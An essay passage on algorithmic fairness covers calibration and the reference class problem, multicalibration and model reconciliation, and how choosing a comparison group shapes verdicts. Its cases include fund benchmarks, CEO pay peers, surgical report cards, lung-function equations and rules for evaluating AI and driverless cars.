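These scores are calibrated by race, since the average is 80% for Black people and 80% for white people. They are also calibrated by age and within each combination of race and age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her score of 8 implies a probability of 80% if the judge thinks of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a 20-year-old white woman. It also implies 65% if he thinks of her as a white woman and ignores her age. An official who checked only race and age would certify that her 8 means the same as everyone else's. (Actuarial fairness has the same limitation, because it too holds only for the classes an insurer uses.)

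Hu's argument has four premises:

1. Everyone whom an algorithm scores belongs to many groups.
2. Unless the algorithm predicts perfectly, its scores are calibrated in some of those groups and not in others.
3. The rate in a group tells a judge what a person's score means only if that group is the right reference class for that person.
4. Calibration within a few named groups gives no reason to think that they are the right reference classes for everyone with a score.

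It follows that calibration within groups does not ensure that equal scores mean the same thing for different people.

The first premise is uncontroversial, but Hu points out that it is easy to miss in the standard thought experiments. The people in them differ only in whether they are Black or white, or in which of two rooms they are in, so there is no other group to consider.

Hu supports the second premise by arguing that, for any imperfect algorithm, we can define a group consisting of exactly those people about whom it was wrong. This is true, but the same argument applies to a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. The forecaster is miscalibrated among the tosses that landed heads, and we would not call that a fault, because nobody could have picked out those tosses in advance. The premise is more interesting if it covers only groups that a judge could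 identify beforehand. It is then no longer true by logic alone, but it is still very plausible for real algorithms, and it is enough for Emily's case because the court knows that she is a woman.

The third premise is the reference class problem itself, which Hájek thinks arises on every useful account of probability. The fourth is hard to deny. If race were the right reference class for everyone, a judge who knew that Emily was white would have no reason to change his estimate on learning that she was a woman, but in Hu's example he plainly has one.

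Hu adds that the appeal to meaning works only in odd circumstances. A judge has to know that the scores are calibrated within the right classes but have no general way of finding those classes. If he could find them, he could look up the rate for Emily's class and ignore her score. One could reply that an auditor who knew the right classes could certify the scores for judges who did not. But the auditor would still need to have solved the reference class problem for everyone with a score, and the defenders of calibration do not explain how an auditor could do that.

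### Whether calibration is about groups

A defender of calibration can make the weaker claim that it treats groups alike. This means that a woman picked at random from the women who score 8 is as likely to reoffend as a man picked at random from the men who score 8, but we can't conclude anything about Emily from this.

Hu answers that algorithms score people, not groups, so a judge has no separate "woman score" to interpret. The weaker claim also lacks what made calibration attractive, which is that it helped people interpret and compare the scores of actual individuals. Emily gains little from knowing that white and Black people with her score reoffend equally often on average.

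Hedden's own position lies between these two. He is concerned with unfairness to a person because of her group membership, and thinks miscalibrated scores seem to involve it. Hu replies that a judge who acts only on Emily's score of 8 is not treating her as a woman rather than as a white person or a 20-year-old. Other evidence may show that an algorithm does badly on some people because their group is small, but outcome statistics alone cannot show that a person's group is the reason for her treatment.

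The philosopher Benjamin Eva suggests deciding in advance which groups matter, on social and historical grounds. In his example, an algorithm gives drivers with good credit a risk of 5% and drivers with bad credit a risk of 10%. The actual risk is 3.75% for young drivers, whatever their credit, while for older drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. Older drivers with good credit get the same score as young drivers with good credit, who are more dangerous, and older drivers with bad credit get the same score as young drivers with bad credit, who are safer. Eva considers this fair to both age groups because the two errors offset each other. Hu replies that this is no consolation to the older driver with good credit.

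The calibration test is more useful when scores fail it than when they pass, though Hu is right about what calibration cannot guarantee. If women with a score of 8 reoffend 67.5% of the time and men with the same score reoffend 92.5% of the time, the county has found an error it can correct, and doing so would make the predictions more accurate. Passing the test for race and age is much weaker evidence, because the same scores might fail for a group that nobody has checked. Hu allows that calibration may be worth having for such reasons.

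### Repairing a model group by group

Computer scientists have tried to check predictions for many more groups. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a model's predictions to match average outcomes, within a small error, in every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and the usual definition also requires this match at each level of prediction within a group. Unlike the fairness rule of Dwork and colleagues, multicalibration needs no similarity metric, but somebody has to specify the groups.

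When a model fails in some group, it can be repaired by adding Δ to every prediction in the group, where Δ is the group's average outcome minus its average prediction. Roth and colleagues show that this lowers the model's average squared error by exactly μΔ², where μ is the group's share of the population. If f is the prediction for one person and y is the outcome (1 or 0), the repair reduces that person's squared error by (f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)², which equals 2Δ(y − f) − Δ². The average of y − f in the group is Δ, so the average reduction in the group is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Since the group makes up a share μ of the population, the average reduction over the whole population is μΔ².

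In Hu's example, the model starts by predicting 80% for everyone. Women are half the population and their average is 12.5 points lower, so the first repair lowers Emily's prediction to 67.5% and reduces the squared error by 0.5 × 0.125², or about 0.008. The second repair lowers her prediction to 65%, the average for white women, and the third raises it to 70%, the average for 20-year-old white women. Each repair makes the model more accurate for the population as a whole, even though Emily's prediction moves both down and up.

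The repairs must eventually stop if each one corrects a sizeable gap in a sizeable group, because squared error cannot fall below zero. When they stop, the model is consistent with every group on the list. However, Emily's prediction ends at 70% only because the example has three features. If the county also recorded her job and previous arrests, the list could include many more groups that contain her, most of them small.

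Hu thinks multicalibration helps explain what scores mean only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem. This seems correct, but it understates how much a long list of groups can help. For example, a judge using the repaired model would no longer make the mistake about women that calibration by race and age had concealed.

### When accurate models disagree

Two models can pass the checks for the same long list of groups and still give the same person different probabilities. These disagreements affect treatment. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, describe a comparison of three validated scores of coronary heart disease risk, which used similar risk factors but came from different datasets. Guidelines recommended aspirin for high-risk patients but not low-risk ones. For at least 60% of the patients who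 might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used. The scores agreed more often about men than about women.

Roth and colleagues devised a way to settle such disagreements by using the people on whom two models disagree as a reference class. Suppose two models predict reoffending, and for 200 of every 1,000 people, model A predicts a 70% chance and model B predicts 40%. The share of those 200 who reoffend cannot be close to both figures. If the records show that 45% did, A was wrong by 25 points and B by five. Subtracting 25 points from A's predictions for these people lowers its mean squared error across all 1,000 by 0.2 × 0.25², or 0.0125. A now predicts 45% and B predicts 40%, which the two sides may regard as close enough.

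The full procedure first collects everyone on whom the models differ by more than some tolerance ε. It separates the people to whom A gives the higher probability from those to whom B does, because otherwise the differences could cancel out. Within each class, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average must be off by more than ε/2. The procedure repairs the model with the worst error, taking class size into account. It then compares the models again and repeats these steps until they differ by more than ε on less than a chosen fraction α of people.

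The models' own predictions determine which reference class to check, so neither side has to defend one to the other. This improves on a court case in which each party proposes the class that favours it. The two sides only need to agree on a dataset, which should be one that neither model was trained on.

### How much data agreement requires

Suppose both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and we want them to agree within 0.05 on 95% of people, with 95% confidence. If we ignore constant factors, this takes about 0.1/0.05³ = 800 rounds, which a computer can complete in seconds. It also takes at most about √0.1 × ln 20 / 0.05³·⁵ cases, or just under 34,000. Neither figure depends on how complicated the models are or how many features the records contain.

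The constant factors are large, though. With those in Roth and colleagues' original theorems, the limit on the number of rounds becomes 25,600. Their basic guarantee for sampled data, which covers any pair of models, however inaccurate, needs roughly a billion cases to ensure that the models disagree about no more than 10% of people. These figures are for the worst case, so an experiment is a better guide to what usually happens.

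In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets, including the COMPAS records. It never took more than seven rounds, although the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. Disagreement between the models about people whose data the procedure had not used nearly always fell to zero, and the models generally became more accurate.

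These results are encouraging but less complete than they sound. Behzad and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2, so two models that give a defendant probabilities of 45% and 64% count as agreeing. A court that detained everyone above 50% would release him under the first model and detain him under the second. They also treated two models as comparably accurate if their squared errors differed by up to 0.05, which is a lot when always predicting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25.

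When someone reconciles more than two models, the result depends on the order. On one set of income data, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146. On the COMPAS data, the order changed some measures of the remaining disagreement by more than 0.1. Reconciliation therefore still leaves a small choice to make, although a rule could fix the order in advance.

Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, the other will gain some of that accuracy through reconciliation. The proof requires the group's share of the population to be at least √(4ε + 3α). With the tolerances in their experiments, that is √0.95, so the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least 97% of the population. To cover a group of 10%, ε and α would both have to be about 0.0014, and the formula that gave 34,000 cases would then give more than eight billion.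 Minority groups may still benefit in practice without this guarantee.

Multicalibration requires more data than plain calibration. Plain calibration is easy to achieve, because even a model that gives everyone the overall average is calibrated, though it is useless. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that an error of at most ε requires about 1/ε² cases for plain calibration but about 1/ε³ for multicalibration, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many cases for plain calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. For an error of 0.01, the formulas give 10,000 cases for plain calibration and 1,000,000 for multicalibration.

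The higher sample requirement applies when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as the error ε shrinks. Some collections of groups then force a model to learn the rates for narrow classes in detail, which was the original difficulty. With a fixed number of groups, the number of samples needed still grows only as 1/ε². A follow-up, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), finds that some quantities more complex than an average require about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁵ samples.

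### Multicalibration at Meta

Companies with enormous datasets can meet these requirements. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses on hundreds of models. The paper reports that many engineers struggled to say which groups their models should protect, so the method needs only a list of features. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's predictions to find regions where the predictions are wrong, then corrects those predictions. It repeats this until further corrections stop helping on data set aside from training.

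In live tests, the new method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling is an older technique that adjusts all of a model's scores with a single curve. In a test with 1,000 groups, the new method took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while two earlier multicalibration methods took about 1,300 and 5,000. Tax and colleagues note that their results contradict a 2024 study by Dutch Hansen and others, which found that simple calibration methods often do about as well as multicalibration.

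The tests on Meta's models mostly measured accuracy and overall calibration, not calibration in each group. Tax and colleagues did measure errors in groups on 11 public datasets. In groups that researchers had named in advance, their method reduced the largest error by an average of 54%, compared with 51% for an earlier method that was given the names of those groups. When nobody had named the groups, their method reduced the largest error by 56% and the earlier method by 12%. This suggests that an algorithm can find many of the relevant groups without a list. But it can search only the features it is given, and Tax and colleagues warn that its corrections may do harm if the population later changes.

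### What is left to choose

Reconciliation removes one kind of arbitrariness. A county with two models that often disagree can use their disagreements to improve them, instead of having to choose one arbitrarily. But the county still makes several decisions before either model exists.

A risk score also depends on which outcome the model predicts. COMPAS records show arrests, not crimes. Suppose 40% of the people released in each of two districts commit another crime, and police arrest half of those offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. A perfectly calibrated model of arrests will assign a risk of 20% in the first district and 10% in the second. Two such models will agree, and no test against the arrest records will reveal that people in the two districts reoffend at the same rate.

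Someone also has to choose which people to sample. Roth and colleagues promise that two reconciled models will agree on most of the population the data came from, but they acknowledge that the county may care about a different population. If two models had been reconciled on ProPublica's flawed dataset, the procedure would have pushed both towards a reoffending rate about nine percentage points too high.

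The county also decides which features to record. Roth and colleagues reply to critics that any missing detail can go into the records. Their procedure would need no more data even if the records included the position of every molecule in a person's body. This answers a worry about the mathematics, but a defendant usually cannot add a feature to the county's records.

Even recorded features can go unused. If two models both consider only race and age, both will give Emily 80%, and comparing them won't reveal the error about women. To expose it, someone has to bring a third model or name the group. Roth and colleagues therefore propose "contestable" models, which come with a set of data reserved for challenges. Anyone can name a group, and if it is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is far enough from the group's actual rate, the model has to change. The same data can be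 used for a very large number of challenges.

Such a system would reject a challenge from a group that is too small to measure. Among 34,000 cases, a group that makes up one person in a thousand has 34 members. If 70% of them have the outcome, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so a five-point error in the model's predictions could easily go unnoticed. Larger minorities are not fully protected either. When two models' predictions are within five points of each other for 95% of people, the remaining 5% could all belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the population. Roth and colleagues' bound allows the models' average predictions for that group to differ by as much as 55 points.

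Finally, the models still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues call one such person Kasey and concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest that so few people are in his position that a county could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable. Using the more favourable prediction makes sense for a defendant who wants to go home, but it is less helpful to a woman deciding whether to have preventive surgery, because a high estimate could lead to an operation she did not need and a low one could leave her with a cancer she might have avoided.

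## Whether choosing the comparison is a hidden form of power

A county that uses a risk score decides what goes into the records and which people to sample, and defendants have to live with the result. Patients depend in the same way on a hospital's choices, and customers on an insurer's. It is tempting to conclude that whoever picks the comparison has power over everyone the verdict affects, and that few people notice this power because a success rate looks like a plain fact. The argument has four premises:

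1. The choice of reference class or comparison group changes the verdict on an AI system.
2. No neutral rule fixes that choice.
3. The people who choose often gain from the verdict.
4. The people whom the verdict affects cannot see the choice.

It concludes that choosing the comparison is a hidden form of power.

The argument also assumes that somebody acts on the verdict. If a hospital compares its AI with its doctors and then ignores the figures, its choice of which patients to include affects nobody. The argument does not need its premise about gain to establish power, since a judge with no stake in a case still has power over the defendant. Gain matters because it makes misuse more likely.

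### Power, manipulation and honest disagreement

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people can exercise power by keeping a question off the agenda, so that they never have to win a vote on it. Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that people can also exercise power by shaping what others want, so that nobody thinks of objecting.

Control over comparisons works much like control over an agenda. If a hospital committee only ever sees overall success rates, its members can debate the figures without asking about severe cases. A person has power over what gets compared if she can decide which cases or comparison group a verdict uses, and other people's interests depend on that verdict, even if she never harms anyone. Lukes at first counted only influence that went against other people's interests as power, but he later treated power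 as an ability, which its holder may use well, badly or not at all.

Manipulation is a narrower concept, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define as covert influence on someone's decisions, usually through some weakness in how people decide. The target is unaware of what is happening, whereas persuasion offers reasons openly and coercion involves a threat the victim knows about.

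Suppose a hospital manager publishes the overall rates for the 400 patients, 67% for the AI and 82% for the doctors, and leaves out severity. She has the same power, and her readers see the same two numbers, regardless of why she left it out. If she wants to get rid of the AI and expects nobody to ask for the full table, she is manipulating her readers. If she never thought about severity, she has made a mistake. She may also believe that nurses recorded severity after the AI had advised waiting, which would make the overall rates the right ones to use, and a colleague who disagreed could argue the point with her.

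A single comparison is therefore weak evidence of motive. Many comparisons together can be stronger evidence, because honest choices and honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the person who makes them. If the choices usually help that person, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers have looked for this pattern in finance and medicine.

### How far the choice can move a verdict

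The choice of reference class changes the verdict on the 400 patients, but it does not change the verdict on every system. Suppose the AI had succeeded in 92% of severe cases and 97% of mild ones, against 50% and 90% for the doctors. Its worst rate would be better than the doctors' best, so its overall rate would be higher than theirs whatever mix of severe and mild patients each treated. Waymo's lead over human drivers is similarly hard to remove, since it disappears only when someone makes four mistakes at once.

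The power to choose a comparison is therefore limited by the range of verdicts the chooser can defend. Nobody can prove that a verdict holds in every class, because someone could always divide the cases by another feature, as happened with the second illness. But a critic who says that the verdict depends on the class should be able to name a reasonable class that changes it.

The premise about neutral rules is also too strong. Statistical tests exclude most of the classes anyone could invent, although they often leave several to choose from, and Goodman was right that likeness depends on which respects matter. A rule can also be neutral without being right. A hospital that commits to a comparison before anyone knows the results may choose a poor one, but not because of the result it would give. The lack of a rule matters most when the people choosing already know the results or can guess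 them.

### Funds that pick their own index

American rules require each mutual fund to show its returns beside those of at least one broad market index, which the fund chooses. In *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, Sensoy (2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that did not match the kind of company they invested in. Funds that did well against the index they had named attracted more money from investors, even after Sensoy accounted for their performance on more suitable measures. Sensoy thought the evidence was consistent with funds choosing mismatched indexes to attract money.

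A fund can also change its index and compare its past returns with the new one, and it has to disclose the old index for only a year. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts?*, collected such changes by hand from funds' prospectuses. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their indexes at least once between 2006 and 2018. The indexes they added had returned 4.81% less over the previous ten years than the ones they already used. If a fund had gained 100% while its old index gained 102%, it could switch to an index that had gained about 97% and report that it had beaten its index.

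Some changes might be honest updates, for example when a fund has moved into smaller companies and wants an index that fits. But the gap was even larger when Mullally and Rossi compared the added indexes with those that best matched the funds' actual strategies, so a search for a better match cannot explain the average change. *Moving the Goalposts?* reports that funds with poor results, high fees or sales through brokers were more likely to change indexes. In the five years after a change, the funds that changed attracted $70 million more from investors than funds that had kept their indexes. New advertising, rather than the new index, may have attracted some of that money.

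Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* summarises a 2024 working paper in which Chen, Evans and Sun studied 3,706 funds and reached a more favourable view of the industry. Between 2008 and 2020, the share of fund assets with a mismatched index fell from 45% to about 28%, mainly because specialised funds switched to indexes that matched their strategies. Among funds with broad strategies, mismatched indexes were not associated with flattering results. Both sets of findings can be true, since some funds may correct their index while others look for an easier one. But the decline suggests that investors and competitors put some limit on how long a flattering comparison lasts.

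### Which chief executives count as peers

Company boards often set a chief executive's pay by looking at what a group of peer companies pay theirs. The New York Stock Exchange did this for its chairman, Richard Grasso, who received a $187 million package. Its peer group included Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and other financial companies, some many times its size, but no other stock exchange. The exchange could reply that it competed with these companies for talent, and executives did move between them. The list could be read as self-dealing or as a fair description of the job market.

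Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, studied the peers chosen by 657 large American companies. For each company, they estimated how likely it was to pick each of about 900 possible peers, given industry, size and features such as whether executives had moved between the two companies. They then paired every chosen peer with an unchosen company that had been about equally likely to be picked, and compared the two chief executives' pay. At the median company, the chosen peers paid $470,480 more, or 10.7%. Chosen peers typically paid more than their matches at 55% of companies and less at 35%.

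The gap was $859,860 at companies with 16 or fewer peers and $162,490 at companies with more. This fits the suspicion that companies choose highly paid peers deliberately, because a few such peers can move the median of a short list more easily. The choice also seems to affect pay. When the median pay of a company's peers was 1% higher, its chief executive earned about 0.58% more, all else equal. If higher peer pay causes this difference, peers who earn 10.7% more would raise a chief executive's pay by about 6%, or about $380,000 at the median company, where the chief executive earned $6.1 million.

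When a board judges performance instead of pay, weak peers make for a flattering comparison. *Peer Firm Selection and Executive Compensation* found that about 57% of the peers named between 2006 and 2015 were used to judge both pay and performance, and that companies managed to find peers with high pay and low expected performance. The companies that did this most paid their chief executives more than expected and had worse share returns the following year.

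Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, offer a serious objection. A board with an unusually able chief executive may compare her with other able, well-paid people, and matching companies by their own features will miss this. The paper splits the pay gap into a part associated with signs of talent, such as past performance and mentions in the business press, and a part associated with weak oversight. The talent part had between two and almost ten times as much effect on pay. In one illustration, a one-standard-deviation difference was worth up to $1,811,000 for talent and $184,000 for weak oversight.

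This split depends on how well the signs measure what they stand for. A chief executive who is often in the press may also have more influence over the board, and the method would then count that influence as talent. Even so, self-interest probably explains less than the full $470,480, perhaps much less.

### Patients who became sicker on paper

In 1989 New York became the first American state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The state adjusts death rates for how ill the patients were by dividing the number who died by the number expected from their recorded risk factors, then multiplying by the state's average death rate.

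Suppose the average death rate is 3% and a surgeon loses 6 of 200 patients. If the records imply five expected deaths, the surgeon's adjusted death rate is 6/5 × 3% = 3.6%. Recording more risk factors moves the patients into a reference class with worse prospects. If this raises the expected number of deaths to eight, the adjusted rate falls to 2.25%, although the same patients have died.

Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that, between 1989 and 1991, the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Green and Wintfeld attributed about 41% of the fall in the adjusted death rate to changes in recording.

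The patients' health is unlikely to have changed so fast. But surgeons may have recorded too little before the reports gave them a reason to be thorough. If so, the later figures were closer to the truth. Honest correction and exaggeration both raise the totals, and telling them apart would require checking patients' charts.

Surgeons can also change which patients are counted by turning away the sickest. Leivaditis and colleagues list this among the possible effects of public reporting, along with modest improvements in some outcomes. If risk adjustment were perfect, a surgeon would gain nothing by refusing these patients, so surgeons who do refuse them presumably doubt that it is.

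The reports may still have done some good. Using New York's data for 1991 to 1999, Cutler and his co-authors found that hospitals identified as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and then lowered their adjusted death rates. However, *Cardiac surgery report cards* notes that deaths from heart surgery fell across the country, including in states that did not monitor quality.

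### How much of this carries over to AI

AI developers who test their own systems have even more ways to choose the comparison. They can keep one measure of fairness and change the groups it covers, or keep the groups and look for a measure that the system passes. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff (2024) call this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

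A company that tested Emily's risk score by race and age but deliberately left out sex would be choosing groups in this way. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS would count as choosing the measure only if Northpointe had picked it because COMPAS passed. There was also a good reason to use that measure, because it suits a judge who needs a prediction.

This work explains what developers could do, which is weaker evidence than a count of what hundreds of funds and companies did. To repeat those studies for AI, researchers would need to know which comparisons each developer could have published and what each would have shown. They can work this out for funds and chief executives because returns and pay are public, but an AI company's records usually aren't.

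*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for driverless cars. The operator often has the most complete data on mileage and failures, and may have a stake in the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues do not think this invalidates the operator's evaluations, because outsiders may be unable to make the calculation.

Their paper also describes how misleading comparisons can arise without anyone designing them. California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report disengagements, when the automation stopped driving and a person took over. But companies chose different vehicles and routes, so a low disengagement rate might reflect an easy route. The state did not intend the reports as a ranking of companies, and anyone who uses them that way is making an error, even if the ranking suits them.

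AI companies have similar reasons to prefer a flattering comparison, so their figures are probably skewed in their favour too, as Tesla's tenfold claim was. The finance studies do not show how large the skew is for AI. People who buy funds through brokers may be easier to impress than a hospital with its own statisticians. But fund investors can look up how other indexes performed, whereas a hospital that buys an AI system may have no other results to check.

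### Choices that anyone could have seen

The fourth premise, that people cannot see the choice, is often false. From December 2006, US regulators required companies to name the peers they used to set executive pay. If secrecy had been the main cause of the bias toward highly paid peers, the bias should have shrunk. *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* (Faulkender and Yang, 2012) compared the first peer groups, which boards had mostly chosen before regulators announced the final rule, with those of the next three years. Companies added peers with higher pay and dropped peers with lower pay. The bias grew at companies where large investors held few shares, directors were busy on other boards, or shareholders had complained about pay.

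Fund investors could also see the comparison, because funds name their index in the prospectus. The word "hidden" is misleading when a company has published its choice, even though many people do not look and others look but cannot test an alternative. The influence can still be covert in the sense used by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, since people may read the name of an index without realising how it affects their judgement.

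Disclosure may have more effect when someone with influence acts on it. *Why Have CEO Pay Levels Become Less Diverse* (2026) describes a move towards standard peer groups based on industry and size. It attributes the move to required disclosure, shareholder votes on pay and the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Boards lost some of their freedom to pick flattering peers, but the advisers gained influence over which companies count as similar. A standard peer group can also be a poor fit for an unusual company.

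### A reference population that decides who is ill

People can hold the power to choose a comparison without gaining from it or hiding anything. Doctors test lungs by measuring how much air a person can blow out and comparing it with the amount expected of a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. Many also matched patients by race. Equations published in 2012 gave lower expected values for Black and Asian people. A race-neutral version from 2022 uses the same data but effectively averages across racial groups.

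Suppose a Black veteran blows out 2.75 litres in one second. If the race-based equation expects 3.7 litres and the race-neutral one expects 4.0, his lung function is 74% of normal by the first and 69% by the second. If his other measurements do not change the result, the Department of Veterans Affairs would rate his disability at 10% using the race-based figure and 30% using the race-neutral one. The difference was worth about $4,100 a year at 2023 rates. But under a national standard for firefighters, the race-neutral figure could disqualify him, while the race-based figure could let him serve.

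Madhusoodanan's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes a study of more than 350,000 people, which estimated that switching to the race-free calculator could change whether or how 12.5 million Americans are classified as having impaired breathing. Annual disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. About 754,000 Black adults could become ineligible for firefighting and 1.27 million white adults could become eligible, though presumably most of the people counted were not seeking firefighting jobs. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates and expects a smaller impact.

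The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well, so the choice between them could not be based on accuracy. With the usual cut-off, the race-neutral equations detect more disease among Black patients but also produce more false alarms. Among white patients, they detect less disease and produce fewer false alarms.

Defenders of slavery used lung measurements to argue that Black people were inferior. But the recent equations could have these effects without any bad intent, because comparing patients with healthy people of the same race looks like a sensible use of a narrow reference class. If the supposedly healthy Black people in the data had more undetected lung disease, the equations would have treated some of that disease as normal.

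People with something to gain could then use the comparison. Utne Reader's *Twisting Lung Function Measurements Based on Race* describes how Owens Corning, facing claims from workers with asbestos disease, asked a Maryland court to apply race-specific criteria. Black workers would have had to show lower lung function and worse symptoms than white workers to receive compensation. Judge Joseph Kaplan refused the request, although it was consistent with the guidelines of the American Thoracic Society, a leading association of lung specialists.

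The society now endorses only the race-neutral equations, but it cannot make anyone use them. *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*, from Mass General Brigham, reports that the system's hospitals and those of the University of California, San Francisco, have switched. It also describes a call to remedy the harm to patients whose impairment the old equations may have understated. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, point out that a laboratory cannot switch equations as easily as a website can update a risk calculator. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, recalculating one laboratory's results left fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients with normal tests. Until every laboratory has switched, the same patient's lungs may be classified as normal at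 one laboratory and abnormal at another.

### Critics choose comparisons too

Opponents of a system can pick an unfavorable comparison as easily as its owner can pick a favorable one. Counting every minor contact against Waymo, for example, would make its cars look worse than human drivers. A critic may also have something to gain, such as a contract for a rival system or a bigger audience.

Even researchers who study biased comparisons have to choose a comparison themselves. Albuquerque and colleagues matched companies in their own data using two published methods. The chosen peers paid 13.3% more than their matches under Faulkender and Yang's method, and 3.7% more under Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen's. Both methods show a bias in the same direction, which is good evidence that it exists. But a critic of company boards could quote the larger figure, and a defender the smaller.

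Another objection is that every measurement involves choices, so calling each one an exercise of power would make the word useless. The earlier definition of power avoids this problem if we treat power as a matter of degree. A choice gives someone power only to the extent that a reasonable alternative would have changed the verdict and that people act on the verdict. The researchers who defined normal breathing had a great deal of power, while an analyst who rounds the AI's success rate to a whole number has almost none. The original argument therefore works for some choices of comparison and fails for others, and it can show that the chooser has power without the premises about gain and secrecy.

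People can also challenge a comparison when its method is public. Jeter and colleagues could dispute the AI Clinician's results because they knew how its developers had evaluated it, and the developers had to answer them. But people who know the method cannot always change it. A veteran could have looked up both lung equations and calculated that he would receive a larger payment under the other one, but he could not choose which one the department used.

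## Who could make the choice and under what rules

Someone has to choose which lung-function equation sets a veteran's payment and which drivers a robotaxi must match. The developer, a legislature or regulator, the people affected, a court or an independent body could make this choice. They know different things and have different reasons to prefer one verdict to another. Procedural rules can limit how freely any of them chooses.

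### Developers with a duty to disclose

A developer usually has the fullest records of its own system and the most to gain from a good result. Gaps in those records can work in its favour. Tesla acknowledges that damage to a car's communication systems may affect its ability to capture some events. Senator Markey's office argues in its letter that Tesla's figures may therefore miss some of the most serious crashes, because those crashes can destroy the equipment. Outsiders would struggle to check, because Tesla withholds details of its crash reports as confidential business information. NHTSA does not require companies to have their public safety statistics independently verified.

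A law can leave the choice with the developer but make the developer declare it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. The technical documentation must explain why the metrics suit the system.

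These duties do not prescribe a metric or require a comparison with people. A company selling the AI from the example of the 400 patients could declare a success rate of 67% without publishing the doctors' 82%. It would also be the first to judge whether separate figures for severe and mild cases were appropriate. Most of the duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

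### Parliament and ministers

Legislators can choose a comparison before any company's results depend on it, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. But legislators rarely know the technical details, so they tend to agree on a general phrase and leave others to interpret it.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Parliament thus chose one of the more demanding driver standards discussed earlier, but did not define it. While the bill was before MPs, the minister Anthony Browne told them that consultation would settle what the phrase meant (Parallel Parliament, *Automated Vehicles Bill* debate, 2024).

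The Department for Transport published the draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). Under the statement's tenth principle, anyone who judges a vehicle by comparing it with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances. The drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. This would prevent a company from claiming success by showing that its cars crash less often than drunk drivers do.

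However, this description fits the attentive driver better than the careful one. In the earlier example of a child running into the road, the attentive driver hit the child, while the careful one had already slowed down. Both drivers would qualify under the tenth principle, unless "traffic rules" includes advice about slowing down near schools. Under other principles, vehicles should anticipate hazards and be considerate around children, so an assessor could still fail a car that drove like the attentive driver. A company that relied on crash statistics alone could meet a weaker standard than the one Parliament wrote.

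The department decided against a numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. It expects British trials to be too small to support statistical conclusions for some time. If careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a company would need about three million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer, because cars that were no better would have a 5% chance of matching that record (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The department also notes that safety varies between types of road and that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Assessors will instead look for behaviour such as smooth control and early reactions to hazards.

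These are good reasons, but ministers also have something to gain from a standard that companies can meet. The Act would have allowed them to require more than careful and competent driving. The department chose the minimum partly because a higher standard might delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. Another reason was that matching a planned United Nations regulation would make it cheaper for companies to enter the market. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

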